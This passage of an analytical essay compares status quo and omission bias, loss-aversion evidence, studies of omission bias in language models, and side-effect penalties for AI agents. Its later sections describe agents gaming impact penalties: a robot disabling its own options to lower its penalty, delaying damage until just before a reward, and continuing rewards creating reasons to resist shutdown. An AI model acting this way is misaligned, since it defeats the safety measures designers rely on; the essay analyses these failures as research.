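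That slightly favours omission bias over status quo bias. Employees may also take the default as the firm's advice, forget about it, or want to avoid the form. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger default effects where people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Field data can't easily hold all these factors constant, so separating the two biases requires experiments.

### Regret, choice and matching

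In *Status-quo and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1992) added two people to the story of Paul and George. Frank's investment manager asked whether he would object to a switch from Company B to Company A. Frank did not object, so he lost his old shares without doing anything. Henry's manager proposed a switch from A to B, and Henry acted to keep his shares by objecting. Each would have been $1,200 better off if he had given the other answer.

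Twenty people ranked the four men by how bad each would feel, with 1 for the worst. They also ranked four people in each of four other cases: a change of flight before a crash, a change of course section before a bad grade, a change of employer before a layoff, and a taxi shortcut that makes a passenger miss a plane.

| Person | What he did | Shares at the end | Mean rank, share story | Mean rank, all five cases |
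|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | nothing | the same | 3.35 | 3.37 |
| George | switched | different | 2.05 | 1.99 |
| Frank | let a switch happen | different | 2.20 | 2.13 |
| Henry | stopped a switch | the same | 1.40 | 1.52 |

Frank and Henry make the best comparison because a manager asked each of them a question. If regret came from giving up the status quo, Frank would feel worse. But in all five cases people expected Henry to feel worse, even though he kept his original shares. Fourteen of the twenty participants gave that ranking in most cases, and four gave the opposite one. Comparisons with Paul and George are less reliable because the manager's question makes the other answer easy to imagine, which may itself increase regret.

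Regret after a bad outcome isn't the same as a preference beforehand, so the second experiment was about choices. Fifty people worked through five problems in which each option was better in one respect, such as two insurance policies with different deductibles and co-insurance rates. They first filled in one of the figures so that the two options seemed equally good. Then they chose between them in nine versions, which varied which option they already had and which one required an action. Three of the versions show the logic:

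| Present policy | If the person does nothing | If the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| B | stays with B | gets A |
| A | moves to B | keeps A |
| B | moves to A | keeps B |

The first and second versions differ only in the status quo, so somebody who picks B in the first and A in the second is favoring the status quo. The first and third versions differ only in the result of doing nothing, so somebody who picks B in the first and A in the third is favoring inaction.

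Each problem allowed six comparisons of either kind. People gave conflicting answers in about a quarter of them, so usually neither factor changed the choice. The table shows which way the conflicting answers went, where 50% means no bias.

| Comparisons | Answers that favour the predicted option |
|---|---|
| Omission bias, all | 72% |
| Omission bias, neither option is the status quo | 67% |
| Omission bias, one option is the status quo | 71% |
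| Status quo bias, all | 51% |
| Status quo bias, both options require an action | 62% |
| Status quo bias, one option comes about by itself | 49% |

(These are averages over people, so the overall figure for omission can be higher than both of the figures below it.)

As a group, these people behaved like the chooser with an inaction reference point in the trade example. They tended to refuse an exchange that needed an action, but accept the same exchange when it was going to happen anyway. In the second case, an agent with a starting-state baseline would have stopped the exchange.

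The 62% suggests a modest preference for the status quo. It comes from the versions in which doing nothing was not possible, so omission bias could not hide or cancel such a preference, and it is significantly above 50%, though only just. In their next paper, however, the same researchers summarize this experiment as having found no preference for the status quo when both options required action.

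The third experiment compared choosing with matching. In a matching task, people fill in a missing figure, such as a deductible, that would make two options equally attractive. People did not ask for more from the alternative when one of the options was the status quo, which they should have done if owning an option made its disadvantages seem smaller. When the same people had to decide whether to object to a change, they favoured the option that came about without action, even when acting would have kept the status quo. So the bias appeared when people had to decide whether to act, but not when they only had to value the options.

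### Loss aversion with a different reference point

Ritov and Baron concluded that at least part of the usual status quo bias is omission bias. They say loss aversion can still explain their findings, but only if people measure gains and losses from the result of doing nothing rather than from what they have now.

In the insurance example, suppose that doing nothing leads to policy B. If people measure gains and losses from B, the loss in choosing A outweighs the gain, so they take B whichever policy they had before. If they measure from the status quo, people who now have A should resist moving to B as strongly as people who now have B resist moving to A, but the resistance was not equal.

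They mention a second possibility, that people are only averse to losses they cause themselves. That would also produce a bias towards omission.

A third account, norm theory, does not assume unequal weights. It holds that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do. They therefore compare the result of an act with what would have happened otherwise, while an omission feels neutral whatever its result. This predicts that acts look worse than omissions when they turn out badly and better when they turn out well.

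All of these decisions were hypothetical, and participants had no time to get used to the policy that was supposedly theirs. Ritov and Baron grant that familiarity might matter more for things people have lived with. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about long-held possessions, such as the economist's wine cellar, than about unfamiliar choices, such as those on a form that arrives in the post.

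### When doing nothing also brings change

Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, went further and let the status quo, the result of acting and the result of not acting all differ. For example, a pension fund earns 7% now and will earn 8% next year, while a new fund will earn 9%. Someone who does nothing stays in the same fund, but the interest rate still changes from 7% to 8%.

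If people measure outcomes from the status quo and merely pay more attention to acts, omission bias should be stronger when both options are losses than when both are gains. In the first experiment, 62 students compared two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels when the other option would have made them 10,000. One had switched and the other had not. About 68% expected the one who had not switched to feel better, and the share was the same when both options lost money. When the investors had ended up with the better of the two outcomes, the share was 39% for both gains and losses. The students' judgments therefore depended on how the outcome compared with the forgone option.

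A status quo carries information as well as serving as a reference point, and the two are hard to separate. In an experiment on vaccination, participants were told that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children next year, and that the vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. When the vaccine would kill 1 in 10,000, a fifth of the 41 participants said they would probably not vaccinate their child, and when it would kill 9, half said so. They were also less willing to vaccinate when last year's death rate had been low, although the predicted rate for next year was the same. This difference suggested that the status quo affects omission bias. But when the researchers asked another group to explain such answers, several said they took last year's rate as evidence about next year's, despite the stated prediction. None said that a loss from the present state ought to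 count for more.

The status quo did have an effect that acting or not acting can't explain. In the second experiment, 63 people rated how advisable each option was on a scale from −100 to 100. Options that left the interest rate unchanged scored 8.4 points higher than options that changed it, other things being equal. For unemployment rates, the difference was 6.7 points. Both effects are small on a 200-point scale.

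The fifth experiment tested the two biases with separate sets of items. Participants imagined taking medicine for high cholesterol. In one set, they had to choose between the old medicine and a new one, with no default. In the other, the pharmacy would keep sending the old medicine unless they asked for a change. Of the 89 participants, 30% rated staying above switching in the first set and 25% did the reverse, so there was no clear status quo bias. In the second set, 44% rated doing nothing above acting, and 22% did the reverse.

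In the second comparison, doing nothing also meant keeping the old medicine, so the 44% could reflect both biases. The evidence for omission bias comes from the first set, where attachment to the old medicine alone had almost no effect.

Baron and Ritov also looked for direct evidence of which reference point people used, and the results were mixed. People rated both options higher when doing nothing led to the worse result, as expected if they were comparing each option with the result of doing nothing. But when they gave a rating of exactly zero, which was rare, it tended to be for the option nearest the status quo.

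### Which bias is larger

Schweitzer (1994) separated the two biases in a similar way and found both. According to Baron and Ritov, his participants preferred omission when neither option was the status quo, and preferred the status quo when neither option was an omission. Baron and Ritov accept that the usual status quo bias seems to combine two effects. Given the 62% in the 1992 data, Schweitzer's second result looks less exceptional than they suggest in their summary. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010), in *Loss Aversion and Status Quo Label Bias*, add that the label "status quo" alone can make an option more attractive.

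Most replications test each bias separately. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the replication of Samuelson and Zeckhauser mentioned in the first section found status quo bias in questions about a budget, an investment portfolio and college jobs. Baron and Ritov note that keeping the status quo in the original study required no action, so repeating its scenarios can confirm the effect but can't separate a preference for the status quo from a preference for doing nothing.

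Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a classic experiment on omission bias with 313 people, who again judged harm through action more harshly than the same harm through inaction. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which is a reason for caution here because the comparison with an agent is about decisions.

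On balance, the evidence still suggests that a preference for doing nothing accounts for more of what people call status quo bias than attachment to the present state does, at least when change will happen without any action. It does not support the claim that this attachment is an illusion. The experiments that directly separate the two also used small groups answering hypothetical questions, and the key choice experiment had 50 participants.

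### Whether loss aversion is needed at all

A more radical view is that neither reference point is necessary. *A Psychological Law of Inertia and the Illusion of Loss Aversion* (Gal, 2006) argues that people stay where they are unless they have a motive to move. Most people who imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver would not swap it for one minted in Philadelphia. Because the coins are worth the same, swapping them involves hardly any loss, but people also have no motive to swap. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2018) extends the argument and concludes that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains.

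If inertia means not acting without a motive, it predicts Ritov and Baron's main result. A person who is nearly indifferent between two policies won't act to bring about a change or to stop one that would happen by itself. Loss aversion can explain this result only if the reference point moves. Inertia is a weaker explanation when both options require an action, because some people still seem to prefer what they have even though they can't keep it by doing nothing.

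Critics replied that loss aversion exists but depends on circumstances. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) defended a "contingent" version, and Higgins and Liberman (2018) asked for closer attention to which reference point people have. Collins (2019) reviews the dispute in *The case against loss aversion* and finds the evidence from endowment and status quo effects weak, because inertia also explains those effects. The evidence from risky bets, in Collins's view, may be better.

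Even for bets, though, the wording of the question can introduce a status quo. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, compare two presentations of a gamble with a 50% chance to win $2,000 and a 50% chance to lose $500. When asked whether they would play, 45% of people said yes. When asked to choose between the gamble and $0 for certain, 78% took the gamble. If we ignore curvature, a person should refuse only if λ is above 4. If refusals measured λ, most people in the first group would have a λ above 4 and most in the second would have one below 4, even though the gamble was the same. In the first question, refusing means leaving things alone, while the second presents both options as choices.

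Estimates of λ therefore depend on how researchers ask. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, Eldad Yechiam points out that the 1979 paper on prospect theory reported no experiments to support loss aversion. Many experiments have followed. The largest synthesis so far, Brown, Imai and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), covers 607 estimates from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017 and reports a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval of 1.820 to 2.102.

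Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists this alongside Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate and two earlier syntheses by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018). The last column gives the weight of the equivalent truncated penalty for a person who cares only about gains and losses.

| Estimate | Evidence | λ | Equivalent β |
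|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | their own experiment | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates, several disciplines | 1.955 | 0.955 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model | 0.49 or 0.73 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses | 1.31 | 0.31 |

This spread in λ changes the outcome of the earlier trade example, in which a loss-averse person could give up 1 to get 1.5 and refused whenever λ was above 1.5. The person refuses if λ is 1.955 but accepts if it is 1.31.

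Part of the spread comes from the range of amounts on offer. In one set of experiments, loss aversion appeared when gains went up to $40 and losses only up to $20, and it vanished when both had the same range. This is possibly because people judge an amount against the others they have seen. In the first case, a $20 loss is the largest in its range, while a $20 gain is only in the middle. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) had defended loss aversion even for small losses. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) repeated their tasks and got the same result with the original design. Then they made gains and losses symmetrical, showed them in random order and removed the status quo effects. In five studies with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts.

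Yechiam and Zeif (2025) later reexamined the meta-analytic evidence and judged loss aversion not robust. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, cites both them and Brown and colleagues for the finding that λ depends on the range of gains and losses. Brown and colleagues themselves make the milder claim that few features of a study's design were substantially correlated with its estimate of λ. Both sides could accept that a typical laboratory estimate is close to 2, but they disagree about whether that number reflects the participants or the tasks they were given.

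Chen's work shows how apparent loss aversion could come from the situation. In a simple model, an agent with no loss aversion can take a safe step or a gamble, and the game ends if its wealth falls to zero. In the main example, the safe step adds 1, and the gamble adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise takes away 30. Because ruin is possible, value is a curved function of wealth. Far from zero, the value lost in a losing gamble is about 2.23 times the value gained in a winning one. The losses are somewhat larger than the gains in this example, but Chen's formula still gives about 2.14 when they are equal. Chen does not offer this as an explanation of human behaviour, but it does mean that a ratio of about two doesn't prove a special dislike of losses.

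The evidence supports a narrower claim than the textbook one. People do seem to weigh losses more than gains when the stakes are high, and often when the question makes refusal the default. The evidence for a bias towards inaction is stronger than the evidence for λ, the loss-aversion coefficient that was supposed to explain it.

### Omission bias in language models

Researchers have put similar questions to language models, which can be given the same choice hundreds of times. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set a better overall result against a moral rule. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants. The preprint, *Large Language Models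 Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, and a preregistered second study with 490 people found the same. Cheung and colleagues report that in the second study every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not have. Rewording the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in more everyday dilemmas, in which people showed neither.

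The tendency to say "no" matters for the larger test that followed. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize the earlier work in *OMIT the Action* for using only 13 paired stories, and they built 218 new pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for the driver's word, and the model has to say whether it would have the friend go ahead. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the model has to say whether it would stop the friend.

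| Go ahead? | Stop the friend? | What the answers favour |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | inaction, whatever happens to the deer |
| yes | yes | action, whatever happens to the deer |
| yes | no | killing the deer |
| no | yes | keeping the deer alive |

Lee and colleagues count only the first pattern as omission bias. The results for eight models, as shares of the scenarios:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
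|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

(B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of model size.) In each of the three families, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini had the least, but it intervened both times in nearly a quarter of the scenarios, which is no more consistent than omission bias.

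These rates are high partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose their scenarios. They started from 657 usable scenarios and kept those on which a model gave opposite verdicts when playing different moral philosophers. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% in the scenarios they kept and 12% in a random sample of the others. This is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but the 30% rate doesn't describe everyday advice.

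A more serious problem is that "no" always means doing nothing. A model biased towards answering "no", as most of Cheung and colleagues' models were, would score high on omission bias even if it had no preference between acting and not acting. A version in which "yes" meant leaving things alone ("Will you let your friend go ahead?") would separate omission bias from the bias towards "no".

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with different instructions. Asking the model for step-by-step reasoning helped on average, and so did asking it for a general moral principle before the decision. Asking it to imagine the same situation with the default reversed made the bias worse, which is surprising because this instruction resembles the test itself. The model gave a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it may have used its later reasoning to justify that answer.

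The deer example also shows that the test can't detect status quo bias. A model that prefers to keep the present state would leave the deer alone in the first version and stop the friend in the second. It would answer "no" and then "yes", just like a model that objects to killing the deer. The design therefore separates omission bias from status quo bias but measures only omission bias, because a model with status quo bias can give the same consistent answers as a model without it.

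### Status quo labels and language models

Tests of status quo bias in language models usually change which option is labelled the status quo without changing what inaction leads to. Malberg and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave 20 models a choice between two options, called one of them the status quo, and then moved the label to the other. A model with the bias would choose whichever option had the label. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports that the models leaned slightly towards change on average, whereas experiments by Horton and colleagues (2023) had found a preference for the status quo.

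Instructions may explain part of the disagreement. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT models told to act like people or imitate their answers reproduced the status quo bias of a human sample quite precisely. When told to act with biases, they exaggerated it. This is evidence that the models can imitate a well-known human pattern, but they may not have the bias when they give advice in their own voice.

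Jhang's study is the most careful of these and tests recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang suspected that earlier questions had mixed up a label marking one option as the status quo, a pre-filled default, and an implied recommendation. The study therefore presented each of 32 everyday decisions in separate versions. The status quo and the default were explicitly random, and switching cost nothing. In another version, an independent adviser who knew the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. The models estimated the probability that a given option was better for the person.

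No test confirmed an effect of the label or of the default, and several of the average effects were small. Advice had a large effect on every model. Labels and defaults may influence a language model mainly through the advice they seem to contain, and have little effect when the question makes clear that they contain none. That would fit the vaccine experiment, where some people took last year's death rate as information about the next year's. But Jhang warns that the result doesn't prove the effects are absent. The models also judged what was better for somebody else, and had no action to take or avoid.

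Wording is a problem for all of these tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could shift when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Swapping the options and averaging the results, as Malberg and colleagues and Jhang do, removes some of this noise, but sensitivity to the word "no" needs a separate control.

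None of these studies tests the two biases against each other. Cheung and colleagues and Lee and colleagues vary what inaction leads to, and Malberg and colleagues vary the label. Jhang varies the label and the default separately, but only for a judgment. Ritov and Baron's nine versions would transfer easily to an agent that works on a computer. The agent could face two server configurations that serve the task equally well. In the first version, the present configuration stays unless the agent changes it. In the second, a scheduled update will replace it unless the agent cancels the update. In the third, the agent has to select one of the two before it can go on. An agent that cancels the update is attached to the status quo, and one that lets it run but would not have installed it itself prefers inaction. The third version would show whether any attachment to the present configuration remains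 when doing nothing is impossible.

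## Returning to the reference point after a loss, and resetting it

The experiments in the last section involved single decisions. In a series of decisions, it also matters what happens to the reference point after an outcome moves someone away from it. An agent with an inaction baseline may undo its own effects to return to the baseline, and people who have lost money sometimes do something that looks similar. Kahneman and Tversky remarked in their 1979 paper on prospect theory that someone who has not come to terms with a loss is likely to accept gambles they would otherwise refuse.

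### Trying to break even

Suppose someone has just lost $30 and can bet another $30 on the toss of a coin. Let the loss-aversion coefficient λ be 2.25 and the exponent of the value curve 0.88. If the reference point is still the money the person had before the loss, stopping is worth −44.9. The bet leads either back to 0 or to a total loss of $60, which is worth −82.6. The bet is therefore worth −41.3 on average, and the person takes it. If the person has accepted the loss, the reference point is the money they have now. Stopping is then worth 0 and the bet −12.5, so the person refuses.

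Recovering the money matters so much to this person because their reference point has not moved. If we ignore the curvature of the value function, winning back $30 is worth 67.5 to them, compared with 30 for someone who has accepted the loss. Their liking for risk comes from the curvature, since without it stopping and betting are both worth −67.5.

An agent whose penalty is proportional to its deviation from the baseline resembles a loss-averse person whose value function isn't curved for losses. As long as the baseline stays fixed, the agent is penalized at every step for a past departure until it goes back. This is how offsetting resembles trying to break even. The resemblance doesn't extend to gambling, because a proportional penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

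Thaler and Johnson (1990) studied how earlier gains and losses affect later choices in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), people in that study took more risk after a loss, but only if the bet could bring them all the way back to the reference point. The value curve doesn't predict this restriction. After a loss of $30, even a $9 coin toss, which cannot recover the loss, has a slightly higher value on the curve than declining the toss (−44.7 against −44.9). So people seem to care about the sign of the final total as well as its size.

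### Paper losses and realised losses

Other experiments found that people take less risk after a loss. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, attributed the conflicting results to whether the loss was still on paper or had been realised, meaning that money had changed hands. On this account, a paper loss leaves the reference point where it was and a realised loss resets it.

In the main experiment, participants could bet in four rounds on the roll of a die. They had a one-in-six chance of getting back seven times their stake and otherwise lost it. After the third round, half of them settled up, while the others only learned their results. Among participants who had lost all three times, those with a paper loss, which they had not yet paid, staked more in the fourth round than in the third, and those who had paid staked less.

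Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 people. Each received an envelope with €8 and could bet up to €2 per round. Those who had to settle a loss took the money out of the envelope and handed it back. The table shows how average stakes changed, in cents.

| | Imas, three losses | Merkle and colleagues, three losses | Merkle and colleagues, at least one win |
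|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | +23 | +4 | +13 |
| Realised | −15 | −12 | −9 |
| Difference | 38 | 16 | 22 |

The original difference was based on about 53 people. In the replication, 115 people lost all three rounds, and the difference of 16 cents was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The rise after a paper loss, the part most like offsetting, nearly disappeared. Merkle and colleagues suggest that people may not have needed to raise their stakes. After three rounds, the losers in the paper group were down €2.67 on average. A winning bet of 45 cents would have recovered that, and they were already betting 78 cents.

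The effect also depends on the bet. Merkle and colleagues tested 304 further participants on bets that were either symmetric or usually won a little and occasionally lost a lot, and found that realisation made no significant difference after gains or losses. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) also found little difference when people mostly chose the second kind of bet, and they took less risk after a loss. People may chase losses only when a bet offers a small chance of winning them back.

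Some evidence also comes from real investments. When a mutual fund closes, its investors have to realise their gains or losses. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* finds that what they do with the money is consistent with people treating realised losses differently from paper ones. Merkle and colleagues also cite an experimental market in which Weber and Camerer (1998) automatically sold everybody's shares after each period. The automatic sales significantly weakened the disposition effect, the tendency to hold losing shares too long and sell winning ones too early.

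In the replication, however, people who had realised a loss bet 22 cents less than in their first round. If their reference point had moved to their new wealth and nothing else had changed, they should have bet about the same.

### Losing a gain and throwing it away

People in these experiments try to recover their own losses. An agent that offsets may do the same by repairing damage it has caused, but it may also undo the benefit it was rewarded for producing, like the robot that puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

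The closest human behaviour is gambling with "house money", meaning recent winnings that people don't yet treat as their own. In the model of Merkle and colleagues, a loss that only uses up a paper gain has a weight of 1 instead of λ. Ignoring the curvature of the value function, someone who is $30 ahead on paper is therefore indifferent to a fair bet of $30. Once they have realised the gain, the same bet is worth −18.75 to them. The data fit this quite well, because participants with a paper gain almost never bet more than they had won.

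Such a person will risk going back to the reference point only for a chance to win more. An agent with an absolute penalty scores higher when it goes back, even if it gets nothing in return. A truncated penalty removes that incentive in simple cases, though not in all.

### Restarting the baseline when the agent earns a reward

If closing an account can stop people from chasing a loss, a similar reset might stop an agent from undoing its task. Krakovna suggested this in 2020 for agents that receive occasional rewards for completing something. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the current state and follows what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

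After the restart, the baseline keeps changing as the world would without the agent, so it gives the agent no reason to stop a diner from eating lunch. If the baseline were frozen at the rewarded state, it would be a new starting-state baseline, and the agent would have a reason to stop any later change in the world.

In the conveyor belt example, restarting the baseline reverses the robot's choice. With an absolute penalty and a single reward of 2 for lifting the vase off the belt, the robot scores −1 for keeping it off and 1 for putting it back without a restart. If the baseline restarts just after the robot earns the reward, keeping the vase off scores 1 and putting it back scores −1, because the baseline now includes the rescue and breaking the vase departs from it.

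Restarting the baseline at the reward also makes any damage the agent has already done part of the baseline. In a 20-step task with a reward at step 10 and β at 1, damage of size 1 at step 2 brings a total penalty of 19 without a restart and 9 with one. If the agent delays the damage until step 10, the totals are 11 and 1. The restart therefore gives the agent a reason to delay damage until just before it receives the reward. People who realise a loss can similarly stop counting it against their reference point, but they have still lost the money, while the agent's side effects usually affect someone else.

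Delayed damage is harder to handle. In Krakovna's example, a car must drive along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, doing nothing keeps it moving, and a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. As with the open door, a stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to prevent the damage at that point, even with inaction rollouts. A baseline of inaction from the start does, because it compares the collision with what would have happened if the car had never moved.

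Restarting the baseline keeps that advantage if the only reward is for arriving. Suppose the designer adds a small reward for reaching the halfway point, to help the agent learn, and the red light comes after it. The baseline then restarts with the car in motion, and the collision becomes the default. Krakovna would still compare inaction rollouts at each restart, so the agent is penalized for the expected collision, but after that it again has nothing to gain by braking. If an agent earns some reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and is the same as the stepwise baseline. The rule therefore suits only tasks with rare rewards and no extra rewards for progress.

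Krakovna's other remedy, from the belt example, is to give a reward in every state where the task remains done. This is sensible because a designer can't list everything an agent should avoid but has to describe the task anyway, and keeping the vase whole is part of the task of rescuing it. The penalty can then keep measuring side effects from a point before the rescue, so the car still has a reason to brake.

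A restart requires rewarding the agent only once, so it avoids the objection from Lindner and colleagues that continuing rewards give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. A designer who worries most about that resistance might prefer the restart, at least for short tasks where little can go wrong before the reward. For a car in traffic, forgetting earlier effects seems much more dangerous.

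### A robot that limits its own options

Both remedies assume that the agent will carry out the plan that looks best at the start, which may not hold. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2020 that an agent with a side-effect penalty can have a reason to restrict its own later actions, even though nothing in its surroundings has changed. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), he then looked for the cause.

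In this example, a robot in a small gridworld earns 5 the first time it stands on a blue button, which is eight steps away in a straight line. A red button lies three squares south of the middle of that line, seven steps from the robot's start. The robot's only auxiliary goal is to reach the red button, which is worth 1 and otherwise doesn't matter to it. The penalty is an absolute attainable utility penalty with a stepwise baseline, with β = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.8.

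At n steps from the red button, the extra goal is worth 0.8ⁿ. Each step towards the button raises that value compared with standing still, each step away lowers it, and the penalty counts both. On the straight path, the distance falls from 7 to 3 and rises to 7 again, so the total penalty is:

2 × (0.8³ − 0.8⁷) = 2 × (0.512 − 0.210) = 0.605

Another route is a 46-step detour that stays well away from the red button. On that path the distance rises from 7 to 30 and falls back to 7, which gives a penalty of 0.417.

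If the robot uses a free extra move to disable its ability to go south for the next 12 turns, the soonest it could reach the red button is in 15 turns, by waiting above the button until the block ends and then walking three squares south. (Armstrong's robot disables this ability for more than 30 turns, but 12 are enough.) The one-off penalty is 0.8⁷ − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.175. After that, the robot can walk along the straight path with no further penalty. Wherever it is on the path, it has to wait until the same moment to go south, so the red button is the same number of turns away whether it takes a step or pauses.

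| Plan | Discounted task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk straight to the blue button | 0.839 | 0.605 | 0.234 |
| Take the detour | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Disable going south, then walk straight | 0.839 | 0.175 | 0.664 |

The robot takes the same eight steps with or without the block, and it has no reason to go south. It would still give up as much as 0.43 in reward for the block, because the penalty depends on what it could do as well as on what it does. Someone who controlled the block could repeatedly get the robot to give up reward for it and provide nothing useful in return.

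The other two baselines have the same problem, so it can't come only from the stepwise baseline changing its reference point at every step. Under either of the other two, the robot is compared with one that has stayed seven steps from the red button, so it gains by making sure that it can't reach the button in fewer. Armstrong traces the problem to the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do, so it changes when the agent's possible actions change. Relative reachability also changes with the agent's possible actions.

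If the measure ignored the agent's possible actions, a penalty with a fixed baseline would be an ordinary reward that depends on the present state. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty would depend on the present and previous states, which is also common in reinforcement learning. An agent that maximizes either kind of reward has no reason to limit its own future actions.

Armstrong adds that whether the agent counts as consistent can depend on how the block is described. A designer could keep the robot's list of actions the same and call the block a new state of the world, in which trying to go south does nothing. The agent is then consistent by definition, but it still puts itself in that state and behaves as before. A reader's comment on the post suggests a more practical fix, in which an outside system calculates the penalty as if the robot had all of its original abilities, so the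 block would be useless here. This fix would work less well if the robot could limit itself in ways the outside system didn't recognize, for example by damaging its own legs.

### Plans made before the first bet

People who gamble also restrict their later choices, but for a different reason. In Barberis's 2012 model, a person decides whether to enter a casino that offers a limited series of fair bets. The model uses the later version of prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities. Planning to continue after wins and stop after losses gives a small chance of a large win, which can make the series attractive even to someone who would refuse each bet on its own.

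Once inside, however, the person faces different probabilities. Suppose there are up to five coin tosses for $10 each, and the reference point stays at the money the person came with. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 1-in-32 chance of winning counts as about 10%, while an even chance counts as only 42%. For a plan to stop at the first loss, the table compares stopping with making one more bet at two points. It shows how much each option adds to the plan's value at the start, and how much the option is worth when the person reaches that point.

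| Situation | At the start: stop | At the start: bet again | On arrival: stop | On arrival: bet again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss, $10 down | −7.7 | −9.2 | −17.1 | −14.3 |
| Four wins, $40 up | 3.8 | 4.1 | 25.7 | 24.7 |

Both preferences reverse. Before entering, the person would stop after the loss and continue after the wins. On arrival, the person would rather chase the loss and pocket the wins. (With only five bets, the whole plan is worth about −2.2, so this person wouldn't enter. A longer series makes larger wins possible and can tip the balance.)

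Heimer and colleagues found the same reversal among 187,521 traders at an online brokerage that requires a gain limit and a loss limit for every position. When opening positions, 46% of traders most often planned to get out after a smaller loss than gain, while 32% most often planned the opposite. But after a paper loss, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and after a paper gain they most often sold before reaching the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time positions closed, the median loss limit was larger by 5.46 points.

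Traders might change their minds because they learn something about the market, so Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments, with 2,621 participants in all. In the main one, people could bet 50 cents at a time on fair coin tosses and stop whenever they liked. When asked to set limits in advance, more than 80% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, and on average their gain limit was over three times their loss limit. People who decided as they went along were instead more likely to stop after a win than after a loss. New information can't explain the difference, since the odds were known and never changed.

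Some participants seemed to know this about themselves, because more of them started betting when they could set binding limits. But just as many started when the limits were not binding, and most of those participants then broke their limits. For people who overestimate their self-control, a limit they can change later may do harm by leading them to start betting.

A gambler's commitment protects a plan from the gambler's later preferences by preventing actions the gambler would otherwise take. The robot blocks an action it would never take, and its preferences about where to go stay the same throughout. The block only changes the comparison that determines the robot's penalty, but an observer could easily mistake it for caution.

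### What a stable plan costs

*A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory* attributes the unstable plans in Barberis's model to the weighting of probabilities. The reference point is not the cause there, nor is it in Armstrong's gridworld. If the person in the casino took each probability at face value, a later choice would add to the plan its value on arrival multiplied by the chance of getting there, so the person would rank the options the same way when planning and when choosing. But a stable plan is not necessarily a good one. With a fixed reference point and the same value curve, this person would plan to chase the $10 loss and then do so.

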